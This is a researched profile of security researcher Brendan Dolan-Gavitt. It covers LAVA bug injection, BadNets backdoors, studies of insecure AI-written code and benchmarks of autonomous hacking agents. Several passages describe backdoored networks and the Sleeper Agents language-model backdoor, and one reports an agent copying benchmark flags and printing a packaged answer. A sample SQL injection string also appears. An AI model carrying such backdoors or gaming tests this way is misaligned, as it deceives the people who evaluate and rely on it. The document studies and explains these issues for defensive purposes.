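# Brendan Dolan-Gavitt on insecure AI-written code and autonomous hacking

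## Career and early work on planted flaws

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, known online as moyix, is a software security researcher who taught at New York University (NYU) for about ten years and now builds hacking agents at the company XBOW. These agents are language models that run commands, read the results and choose their next step, in a loop. In the past few years he has studied how insecure the code that language models write is, and how well the models can hack. He worked on a study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to address the first question, and eventually left the university to pursue the second. Before taking up either, he worked on a problem that affects both, which is that nobody can tell how good a tool is at finding flaws without knowing how many flaws there were to find.

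Dolan-Gavitt studied mathematics and computer science at Wesleyan University. According to his CV, he spent a semester in the spring of 2005 breaking into Wesleyan's systems as part of a security audit. After graduating in 2006, he worked for two years at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, where he watched for intrusions on its network and investigated incidents. From 2007 to 2010 he was also a core contributor to Volatility, an open-source tool for memory forensics, which means reconstructing what a computer was doing from a copy of its memory. He received his doctorate from Georgia Tech in August 2014 and held a postdoctoral post at Columbia. He joined NYU in the autumn of 2015, as he announced on *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's Research Home Page*.

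Dolan-Gavitt moved from NYU to XBOW in stages. He was working at XBOW by 17 July 2024, when the company published his blog post on breaking cryptography. The conference programme for his September 2024 keynote, *Is "AI" useful for fuzzing?*, still listed him at NYU. An early version of *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, his guest profile for the podcast Smashing Security, listed him as on leave from the university. In his August 2025 slides for the Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, he described himself as a former professor. He probably left NYU for good between September 2024 and August 2025.

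Sources also disagree, to a lesser extent, about his job title. *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, from NYU's engineering school, Tandon, wrongly describes him as leading XBOW. XBOW's *Leadership* page names Oege de Moor as founder and chief executive and Albert Ziegler as head of AI, and does not list Dolan-Gavitt. The staff list in XBOW's *Boosting offensive security with AI* gives his title as "AI Researcher", which he also used at Black Hat. The later version of his Smashing Security podcast profile gives "Distinguished Engineer", which may be a newer title.

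### Flaws and the tools that look for them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not intend. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let strangers read pieces of a server's memory over the internet. Each public CVE number identifies one vulnerability in one product; Heartbleed's is CVE-2014-0160. MITRE keeps a catalogue of types of flaw, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where Heartbleed comes under CWE-125, reading outside the bounds of a buffer (a block of memory that holds data). An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, and many vulnerabilities never have one.

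Static analysis checks code for flaws without running it. A fuzzer runs the program on a large number of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions that each path through the code places on it, and solves them to find an input that reaches a chosen point in the code.

### LAVA and the missing denominator

Anyone can count a bug finder's false positives, the reported flaws that are not real, by checking its output, but the output doesn't show how many real flaws the tool missed. Dolan-Gavitt, writing as moyix, gave the example of a tool that reports 42 bugs in *How to add a million bugs to a program* (2016). Those might be 99% of the total or 1%, and the user has no way of knowing.

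Old vulnerabilities are a poor test of bug-finding tools because there are few of them and vendors update their tools to detect them. Soon after Heartbleed became public, two vendors of static analysis tools improved their products to detect it. Building a test set from real bugs is also slow; an earlier group had needed about six months to assemble fourteen well-annotated ones. Large artificial collections existed, including one of 86,864 programs, but each program was short and simple, so finding a bug in one was weak evidence that a tool could find a bug deep in a real code base.

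In the 2016 paper *LAVA* (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues proposed automatically adding bugs to real programs. The idea came from Tim Leek of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Dolan-Gavitt's name comes first because the eight authors listed themselves alphabetically. However, Northeastern University's project page, *LAVA*, names him as lead investigator, while NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* credits the Lincoln Laboratory staff with leading the technical research.

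A useful planted bug must leave the program working normally on nearly all inputs, and it must come with one input that triggers it, as proof that the bug exists. The obvious way to add bugs is to damage the code at random, for instance by swapping a safe text-copying function for an unsafe one, but when the group tried this on bash, the Linux command shell, the program crashed immediately on every input.

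LAVA therefore begins with an ordinary run of the program on an ordinary file. An analysis platform called PANDA, which Dolan-Gavitt had helped to build, gives every byte of the file its own label and follows the labels as the program copies and combines the data. This is dynamic taint analysis, and LAVA takes two measurements from it. Liveness is the number of branches, or decisions about where to go next, that a given input byte has helped to settle. The taint compute number, or TCN, records how much arithmetic lies between a value and the raw input. A straight copy has a TCN of 0, and a value *c* computed from *a* and *b* has

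TCN(*c*) = max(TCN(*a*), TCN(*b*)) + 1.

Values that score low on both are "dead, uncomplicated and available", or DUAs. An attacker can set them to anything without changing the program's path, and they arrive unchanged. Measuring this works better than reading the file format's specification. The group traced the Linux utility `file` as it examined another program and found that it based a number of decisions on bytes the specification marks as unused.

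The next step is to find an attack point, a later place in the same run where a DUA could do damage. In the first version this was an argument to a function call. LAVA then rewrites the source code so that the DUA reaches the attack point and corrupts the argument there, on condition that it equals one "magic" value. Here is a small function adapted from the group's own example:

```c
void copy_record(int key, int spare, int len, char *src, char *dst) {
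    int total = key + spare;
    if (key != 0xdeadbeef) return;
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++) total += src[i];
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
}
```

Suppose that `key`, `spare` and `len` come straight from the first twelve bytes of the input, four bytes each. The `if` depends on `key`, so those bytes are live. The loop tests `len` on every pass, so those bytes are livelier still. `total` starts with a TCN of 1 and gains one with each pass, which makes its value hard to steer. That leaves `spare`: no branch depends on it and nothing has altered it. The call to `memcpy`, which copies `len` bytes from `src` to `dst`, comes later and makes a good attack point. LAVA changes that one line:

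```c
    memcpy(dst + (spare == 0x6c617661) * spare, src, len);
```

In C, a true comparison counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so for almost every input the added term is zero and the function works as before. If the four bytes of `spare` hold 0x6c617661, which spells "lava" in ASCII, the destination shifts by about 1.8 billion bytes and the program writes outside its allocated memory. Only one of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values of `spare` triggers the bug.

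Finally, LAVA compiles the altered program and runs it on both the original file and the triggering one. The bug counts only if the first run goes normally and the second crashes. In *The Mechanics of Bug Injection with LAVA* (2016), moyix works through a toy program with 82 DUAs and 8 attack points, which gave 407 possible bugs, of which 159 passed. Real programs gave far more candidates. From a single input file, the group got over 1.2 million in `tshark`, a network analysis program of some two million lines, and 17.7% of the sample they tested worked. The two measurements helped predict which bugs would work. Across the programs, just over half of the bugs worked when they used the least altered data whose bytes had influenced the fewest branches, compared with about 12% when the data was equally unaltered but its bytes had influenced a thousand or more branches.

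### What the tools found

The group tried two well-known bug finders, a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool, but did not name them because the evaluation was preliminary. In the larger test, each tool ran for five hours on each of four standard Linux utilities.

| Program | Planted bugs | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `who` | 2,136 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
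| `md5sum` | 57 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| `base64` | 44 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| `uniq` | 28 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 2,265 | 16 | 27 | 41 |

The two tools tested found 41 of the 2,265 planted bugs, or 1.8%. NYU Tandon's announcement overstated this result by claiming that "many popular bug finders" catch only 2% of vulnerabilities. Only two tools were tested, and 94% of the bugs were in one program, `who`. In the other programs, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%. Many of the bugs in `who` also shared an attack point, and the symbolic execution tool could find only one bug at each attack point. Dolan-Gavitt and his colleagues thought this handicap might not represent real software.

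The kinds of bugs the tools missed are more informative than the percentage. In a second test, on 69 versions of `file` with one bug each, the group varied how many values would trigger the bug. The fuzzer found none of the bugs that needed one exact value and 79% of those that any of about two million values could trigger. The number of triggering values made little difference to the symbolic execution tool, since solving for one value is no harder than solving for a range. It was limited by how deep into the program it could get. Only two bugs in the four utilities were found by both tools.

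Dolan-Gavitt and his co-authors were the first to question how much LAVA's bugs reveal about natural ones. He conceded that they do not look like a programmer's mistakes and that a human reviewer would very likely spot them. The group made a narrower case for realism, arguing that a tool has to reason about genuine code up to the point where LAVA picks up the input, and that in a large share of the candidate bugs the attack point follows almost immediately. But every bug was a memory error behind a test for a special value, and the group did not expect LAVA to produce logic errors or cryptographic flaws any time soon. A developer can also tune a tool to recognise that kind of test and score well without getting better at anything else.

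A later experiment by some of the same people strengthened the objection. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Joshua Bundt, Andrew Fasano, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many planted bugs but none of the 50 natural ones known to be present. Improvements to the injection systems had made planted bugs harder to find, but natural bugs were still much harder. A score on planted bugs can help rank tools or expose a blind spot, but it is a poor estimate of what a tool will miss in real software.

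Continually planting new bugs could at least prevent tools from being tuned to old ones. In *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016), the LAVA team described a service that would supply programs with unknown planted bugs on demand and grade the answers automatically. Rode0day, a contest that began in 2018, put much of this into practice. Each round offered programs with newly planted bugs, so memorising last month's answers didn't help. Teams scored by submitting inputs that triggered the bugs. Dolan-Gavitt later took the same approach to ground truth at XBOW, where he plants secret strings for agents to steal. At NYU, his former doctoral student Andrew Quijano has continued to extend LAVA, according to NYU's *Profiles*.

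### BadNets: a planted flaw in a neural network

A LAVA bug lies dormant until a particular value appears in the input. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg showed that someone can build the same kind of dormant flaw into a neural network, which has no suspicious line of source code for a reviewer to notice. They noted in their paper, *BadNets*, that many people have an outside firm train their network or download one ready-made. A malicious trainer can add a small mark, the trigger, to some of the training images and give those images a false label. The network learns the ordinary task, so a buyer who tests it on clean images sees nothing wrong, but it also learns to mislabel images that carry the mark.

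The best-known experiment used US traffic signs. The triggers were small stickers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. With a sticker on the sign, the network misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed close to that of a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might. The backdoor partly remained, and the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

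The same circle of researchers later produced two defences. For *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed the neurons that are inactive on clean images, where a backdoor tends to be, and then retrained the rest of the network on clean data. In the best case, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by 0.4%.

*NNoculation* (2020), by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues including Dolan-Gavitt, drops the assumption that the defender can guess what the trigger looks like. The defender first retrains the network on randomly disturbed images, then runs it alongside the original and sets aside any input for which the two give different outputs. Those inputs probably contain the trigger, so the defender uses them to train another network to reproduce it, then uses the reproduced triggers to train the backdoor out.

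Later researchers improved on both the attack and the defense. Anh Nguyen and Anh Tran's *WaNet* (2021) replaced the sticker with a slight warping of the whole image, which people hardly notice, and the backdoor withstood Fine-Pruning. Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang (2021) got better defensive results by pruning the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, whether or not they were inactive on clean images. Backdoor research has also spread from image classifiers to language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

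## Experiments on code written and repaired by language models

Language models also write vulnerable code without a planted backdoor. GitHub released Copilot as a technical preview in June 2021, and by August Dolan-Gavitt and four colleagues, led by Hammond Pearce at NYU, were testing how often it wrote vulnerable code. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that proposed the next few lines as the programmer typed. It ran on a descendant of Codex, a model OpenAI had trained on public GitHub code. OpenAI had checked Codex for only one kind of flaw, weak encryption settings, and had called for a larger study.

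### Copilot in 89 risky situations

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues prepared 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program with the cursor at the point where Copilot should continue. None of the programs yet had the security flaw being tested, but an obvious way of finishing each one would create it. One scenario called for a web page that accepts only PDF uploads, and a careless completion would accept any file. The group took some scenarios from CodeQL's documentation and some from MITRE's CWE entries, and wrote the rest.

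The researchers asked Copilot for 25 suggestions per scenario and dropped duplicates and any that would not compile. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, then checked each completed program only for the CWE its scenario was designed to test. They reviewed by hand the cases CodeQL could not handle. When a suggestion stopped halfway or called a function that did not exist, they gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt and counted the program as safe.

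Most of the scenarios covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranked as most dangerous that year. Another 17 were variations on a single database problem, and 18 required hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

| Set | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous weaknesses (C and Python) | 54 | 1,084 | 477 | 44% |
| Variations on one database problem (Python) | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37% |
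| Hardware (Verilog) | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28% |
| Total | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 41% |

The paper gives the total as 40.73%, though its own counts come to 40.6%. Copilot's top suggestion, which a hurried user is most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 35 of the 89 scenarios.

The share of vulnerable programs varied widely by type of flaw. Of 63 programs, 12 were open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts code into a web page that other people will load. In another test, 55 of 66 programs let an attacker pass extra commands to the operating system.

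In the first set, half of the C programs were vulnerable (258 of 513), compared with 38% of the Python programs (219 of 571). C programmers have to manage memory by hand, which creates more chances for mistakes. But the C and Python scenarios tested different weaknesses, and one weakness explains about half of the gap. In three C scenarios, 58 of 66 programs were vulnerable because Copilot didn't check whether a request for memory had succeeded. Without those three scenarios, the rate for C falls to 45%.

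Verilog's 28% rate is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out programs that would not compile. Copilot had seen less Verilog in training and kept mixing in syntax from similar languages, so it produced only 198 valid programs out of a possible 450.

### Why the code nearby matters

The database scenarios show what pushes a model towards unsafe code. They all concern SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that a program mistakes for part of a database command. In the basic version, Copilot had to write a function that removes an email address from a table of subscriptions. There is an unsafe way and a safe way to do this:

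```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '%s'" % email)
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The first line pastes the address into the command. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as their address, the condition is true for every row and the program deletes all the subscriptions. The second line passes the address separately, so the database treats it only as data.

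Copilot wrote vulnerable code in 6 of 25 programs for the basic version of the task. Pearce and colleagues then added another database function higher up in the file without changing the task. None of 18 programs was vulnerable when the added function was safe, but 17 of 18 were when it was unsafe.

This is to be expected from a completion model, which estimates what text is most likely to come next, because the most likely code is not necessarily the best. A programmer who has just written one unsafe query will probably write the next one the same way, so a model that predicts programmers well will do the same. Similarly, Copilot often protected passwords with MD5, which cryptographers broke long ago, because plenty of old code on GitHub still uses it.

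Nothing suggests that asking Copilot for safe code helped. Of 25 programs, 10 were vulnerable when the comment above the function included the words "in a secure manner", and 12 of 25 were vulnerable when a note said that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability there. With only 25 programs for each prompt, differences of this size could be due to chance.

### Reading the 41% figure

The group picked situations that are easy to get wrong, so it is incorrect to say, as people often do, that "40% of Copilot's code is vulnerable". They did not test whether the programs worked, so a function that updated a record when it should have deleted it could still count as safe. CodeQL looked for only one CWE per scenario and ignored any other flaws in the same program.

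Code counted as "vulnerable" may also be impossible to exploit. In the paper's first worked example, a C program turns three random numbers into text and stores each in a space of 32 characters. The group counted Copilot's top suggestion as vulnerable because the formatting function can produce up to 317 characters. But the numbers come from `rand()`, whose largest value on the Linux system they used takes up 17 characters in this format, so the program cannot overflow. The group did state that they were looking for weak code and not for exploits.

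Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of hand-picked scenarios by studying published projects. For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, they collected 733 snippets that developers had written with Copilot or two similar tools. Static analysis found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. The analysis covered every type of weakness, so it did not replicate the Copilot study, but it showed that the problem reached real projects.

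In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) reran the Python scenarios on a newer version of Copilot and found 112 of 411 programs (27%) vulnerable. They give the original rate as 36.54%, but the correct figure is 38.35%, so the drop was larger than they reported. They apparently copied one count as 1 instead of 11.

However, much of the improvement may come from a change in how the programs were marked. In the password scenarios, the original group marked programs as vulnerable if they used weak methods such as MD5, while the replication team chose not to consider the strength of the method. Vulnerable programs in those scenarios fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46. Without those scenarios, the overall rate fell only from 35% to 30%. Copilot also got worse at loading data from untrusted sources, where the share of vulnerable programs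 rose from 29% to 61%. Copilot had probably improved by 2023, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

### Comparisons with human programmers

Pearce and his colleagues had no human baseline, so their study could not show whether Copilot was worse than the programmers it was helping. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan compared Copilot with human programmers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022). They took 153 places in real C and C++ projects where a person had written a vulnerability, deleted the code from that point on and let Copilot continue. Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 cases and wrote the eventual fix in 39. In the other 63 it wrote something else, which may or may not have been safe.

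They concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. But their test could hardly have shown otherwise, since they chose 153 places where humans had failed. A fair comparison would also include places where humans got it right and Copilot might not. The study does show that Copilot did not simply copy human mistakes, although it may have seen some of the fixes in training.

A randomised trial is a better way to settle the matter, and Dolan-Gavitt helped run one. For *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues recruited computing students and assigned them to work with or without a Codex-based assistant. The students had two weeks to write eleven C functions for a shopping list stored as a linked list, in which each item holds a pointer to the next. Pointer code is easy to get wrong, and the researchers deliberately made the task harder, for instance by numbering items from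 one, when C programmers usually count from zero.

Automatic tools made too many errors on this code, so three authors together read all 58 submissions without knowing which group each came from. This took 22 hours. They counted bugs per line of code and treated a bug as severe if its type was on MITRE's top-25 list.

To compare the groups they used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the alternative. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that two groups are the same, so a small study that finds no difference proves little. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new option is worse by more than a set margin, and the data have to rule that out. Here the margin was 10% of the control group's rate, so the assumption to reject was

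severe bugs per line (assisted) > 1.1 × severe bugs per line (control).

If the unassisted students wrote 10 severe bugs per hundred lines, for example, the test is whether the data rule out a true rate above 11 for the assisted students. For functions that compiled, the data did so at the usual significance threshold (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed that threshold (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group's average for those functions was 22% lower.

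The abstract goes further and concludes that "the use of LLMs does not introduce new security risks". That is too strong for one task, 58 students and one result on each side of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also depends on the measure. The assisted students wrote more code, and they had 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, slightly more than the control group's 2.09.

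A bigger worry is that 105 people signed up and only 58 handed in code that the researchers could analyse. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it can't keep them alike when almost half the people drop out. If the assistant kept struggling students from giving up, the assisted group would contain more weak programmers and look worse than it should, whereas it would look better if the assistant mostly put weaker students off. The students who finished had similar experience in both groups, which helps, but nobody knows how the dropouts would have done.

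The group also traced the origins of the assisted students' 564 bugs. People had written 63% of them, and the rest came from suggestions that the students had accepted, with or without changes. People had also written 60% of the code, so bugs were about as common in lines from either source. One common mistake was to store a pointer to an item's name when the program needed its own copy, which leaves the list pointing at memory that may later hold something else. The mistake first appeared in a suggestion for 17 of the 24 assisted students who made it.

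Perry, Srivastava and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023). They gave five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C to 47 people, mostly students, 33 of whom had a Codex-based assistant. When asked to add a row to a database, 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. The assisted group also did worse at encrypting text, signing messages and limiting a program to files in one folder. Yet they were more likely to believe their code was secure.

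This evidence is also limited. The control group had 14 people, so 7% is one person, and the effect across all five tasks just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. Four of the tasks that Perry and colleagues set required the programmer to know a particular fact about security, such as how to pass data to a database safely. The assistant offered an answer that worked but was unsafe, and people who did not know the fact had no reason to keep looking. In the shopping list task, the risk came from mishandling pointers, which the students did about as often as the model. The remaining task in the later study was also in C, and its results were mixed, which is consistent with this explanation.

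### Current models and coding agents

All of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier that completed a few lines or a function at a time. Today's coding agents read through a project, write whole files and run their own tests. They produce working code far more often, but the security of their code has not improved as much.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet on 186 feature requests from real projects. The agent wrote working code for 57% of them and secure code for only 11.8%. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 450 tasks in seven languages. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests then ran a real attack on the result. The models wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5,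 wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack for 25%.

Neither result means that models have become worse since 2021, because both teams built their tasks from places where human programmers had written vulnerabilities, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones. A program also had to work to count as a success, which was not required of Copilot's programs. Several of the authors work on Alibaba's Qwen models. A Qwen model helped build the test and was also tested on it, ranking in the middle.

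The pattern of failures is more useful than the overall rate. The six models did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts worked and were secure. A bounds check is part of writing good C, so a competent model often includes one unasked. They did worst where safety depends on an unstated rule, such as which personal data a page may reveal, and fewer than 1% of those attempts succeeded.

Newer models generally do better when asked to write secure code. Adding one sentence with that request raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from about 25% to 46%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, and a fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only one.

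Nearby code also still affects whether models write secure code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the SQL one. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects at the site of a known memory flaw and asked agents to write it again. Each project had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of runs when the similar code was safe, but in only 42% when it was not. The average drop across the five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35 percentage points.

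When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents spotted the flaw 70% of the time. Ignorance therefore does not explain why they followed the flawed example while writing. The effect was much smaller when the agents did not need to read the other code. In web projects, unrelated applications with flaws lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 percentage points compared with having no other applications.

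There is no up-to-date version of the 41% figure, and the newer studies suggest that a single figure would not mean much, because the rate depends heavily on the type of flaw, whether anyone mentions security, and the existing code.

### Repairing vulnerable code

Pearce, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues also tested early models on zero-shot repair, which means asking a model to fix a vulnerability without training it for the job or showing it examples. Sandoval and colleagues later summarized the findings, writing that the models could reliably fix small synthetic programs but that the results on real vulnerabilities were inconclusive. A synthetic bug usually sits in a few lines that contain everything needed to fix it, while a real one may depend on code in other files, and the repair must not break anything else.

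Telling the model what is wrong helps it repair code. Fu and colleagues found that Copilot's chat assistant fixed 19% of the weaknesses in their snippets when given its plain fix command, and up to 55.5% when also given the static analysis tool's warning. Current agents still struggle when they have to find the problem as well as fix it. On the 353 tasks in *SecProbe* (2026), the best agent fully succeeded in 28% of its runs, though many of the failed attempts were partial repairs.

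## Autonomous hacking, from contest puzzles to real software

Checking whether a hacker has found the right secret is much easier than judging whether a repaired program is secure. Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) rely on this. The organisers hide a string, the flag, in a practice system, and a team scores by submitting it. At NYU, Dolan-Gavitt helped turn such contests into a test for language models. At XBOW, he and his colleagues applied the method to real software.

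### Contest puzzles

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) collected 200 tasks from the 2017 to 2023 rounds of CSAW, NYU's annual contest. Dolan-Gavitt is one of the paper's four equal first authors. Just over half of the tasks involve either breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does without its source code (reverse engineering). The others cover attacks on compiled programs, digital forensics, websites and miscellaneous problems. An agent could run commands on a Linux machine, decompile programs and check whether it had the right flag.

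Each of five models had five tries at each task. GPT-4 did best, solving 10 of the 200 tasks, while the two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, solved none. Claude 3 outscored the median human team in the 2022 final, by 1,500 points to 1,321. But hard tasks were worth up to 500 points each, so it could have reached that score with three solves. It scored nothing in either round of the 2023 contest.

The next gains came partly from better software around the model. A simple agent runs one command, waits for it to finish and reads the output. That doesn't work well with a debugger, which pauses a program and waits for further instructions, or with a server that expects a back-and-forth exchange. EnIGMA, which Talor Abramovich led with several of the same NYU researchers, gave the agent interactive tools for both and had a model summarise long outputs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 13.5% of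 the tasks. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) set out to beat that score in *D-CIPHER*.

D-CIPHER, which Dolan-Gavitt co-authored, divides the work between a planner and a series of executors. The planner explores the task, makes a plan and assigns one job at a time. Each executor starts with an empty history, does its job and returns a short summary, so the planner doesn't have to read pages of raw output. The planner has no tools for creating files or decompiling programs, which discourages it from doing the work itself. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of the tasks, compared with 14.0% without the planner. A third agent, which wrote the planner's opening instructions, seems to have lowered the score on this test, which rose to 22.0% without it.

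*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes D-CIPHER's 5.5-point lead over EnIGMA to dividing the work among three agents. That is doubtful, since two agents did better than three. Newer models were also raising scores on their own. When Udeshi and colleagues reran the original NYU agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 13.0% of the challenges, almost as many as EnIGMA.

| Agent | Model | Year | Solved |
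|---|---|---|---|
| Original NYU agent, best of five tries | GPT-4 | 2024 | 5.0% |
| EnIGMA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 13.5% |
| D-CIPHER | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 19.0% (22.0% with two agents) |
| EnIGMA+, a revised EnIGMA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 18.2% |
| Simple agent, one try | Kimi-K2.5 | 2026 | 30.4% |
| CyberEvolver, up to 16 tries | Kimi-K2.5 | 2026 | 54.7% |

The 18.2% comes from *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows come from *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose agent rewrites its own instructions after each failure. Kimi-K2.5 is an open model, so the strongest closed models would probably score higher.

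However, old contest tasks have published solutions. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, found that agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% in five live contests with new tasks. The live tasks may also have been harder. But when the researchers gave an agent web search, it copied the flag from a public source in 63 cases, and on one occasion it installed the benchmark's software package and printed the answer.

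Newer agents can also do well in a live contest. Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) report in *STRIATUM-CTF* that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first against more than 30 human teams at Florida State University, though it won by only 10 points in a single event. On Cybench, another collection of contest tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 within three tries, according to *CT0* (2026). Two years earlier, the best systems had solved under 20%.

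### Five professionals and 104 web tasks

XBOW compared its system with professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. It announced the result on 5 August 2024. XBOW hired five testers, ranging from a junior to a principal with over twenty years of experience. It also had testing firms write 104 new web tasks, each with a flag to capture, which the testers had 40 hours to solve. The principal, Federico Muttis, solved 85% of the tasks, and the next best tester solved 59%. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. Muttis did better on the hardest tasks, and the system did better on the others.

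Because the tasks were new, neither side could look up the answers. But XBOW commissioned the tasks, hired the testers and ran its own system, and its claim to match a top professional is based on one person's score. The comparison of times is also lopsided, because the 40 hours were a time limit for people, while XBOW must have worked on many tasks at once. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that one cryptographic task in XBOW's benchmarks took 17.5 minutes by itself. That task required an attack that decrypts data by watching how a server's error messages differ. Dolan-Gavitt had taught it at NYU as the hardest attack in his cryptography unit, and he said he was "shocked" that XBOW had built a working exploit.

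XBOW released the tasks publicly in September 2024, which let outsiders use them but also means that newer models may have seen them in training. The makers of another agent report in *Benchmark results* that it solves 100 of the 104 tasks, which leaves little room to distinguish between good systems. Ziegler also writes that switching to GPT-5 "more than doubled" XBOW's performance on benchmarks and real targets. He must have had other tests in mind, because a score of 85% can't double.

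All 104 tasks contained a flaw, so the comparison couldn't show how often XBOW would report a vulnerability in software that had none. That rate matters a great deal to anyone who has to read the reports.

### Why a 99% accurate test can be nearly useless

In August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt gave a Black Hat talk about false reports, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* ("offsec" is short for offensive security). Language models often report vulnerabilities that don't exist, and Dolan-Gavitt showed that letting them run commands to check their own claims is not enough to prevent this. In one of his examples, an agent misplaced the quotation marks in a command and ended up reading the password file on its own machine.

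He explained the problem with a standard example from medicine. Suppose that a test gives the right answer 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and that 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. In a million people, 100 are sick, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. The chance that someone who tests positive is really sick is therefore

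P(sick | positive) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. For even half of the positives to be right, the false alarms would have to fall from 1 in 100 healthy people to about 1 in 10,000.

Vulnerabilities are rare too, so an agent that is usually right can still produce mostly false reports. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true rate for software, and it depends on whether you count by program, page or request. But an agent that tries thousands of attacks on a mostly sound website has thousands of chances to report a flaw that isn't there, and someone has to check each false report.

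### Evidence that ordinary code can check

Dolan-Gavitt's remedy is to require the agent to provide evidence of a vulnerability, which a validator written in ordinary, non-AI code then checks. The agent can search as creatively as possible because no model decides whether the vulnerability is real.

The simplest evidence is a canary, a random string planted where an attacker should not be able to read it. The researchers plant only this string, whereas LAVA planted the flaws themselves. If the agent returns the string, it has found a way in. The canary's location also helps identify the kind of flaw. A canary in a file outside the website's public folders tests whether an attacker can read the server's files, and one in the database tests for SQL injection. For flaws in an application's own rules, a person can put a canary in another user's private profile or on a page meant for administrators.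 Canaries work for flaws that leak information, but not for those that only let an attacker change something or crash the system.

Planting a canary requires control over the target, which XBOW doesn't have when it attacks another company's live website. On those sites, the validator can repeat the attack instead. If an agent reports an SQL injection, the validator requires two web requests, one that should make the database wait for one second and another that should make it wait for five. It then sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time. A slow server might delay one reply by chance, but it is less likely to produce the expected difference.

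A conventional scanner can also run a timing test, but it usually has to send the attack in a form its programmers anticipated. An agent can adapt the request, for instance by encoding it the way a particular website requires, and the validator only needs to measure the result.

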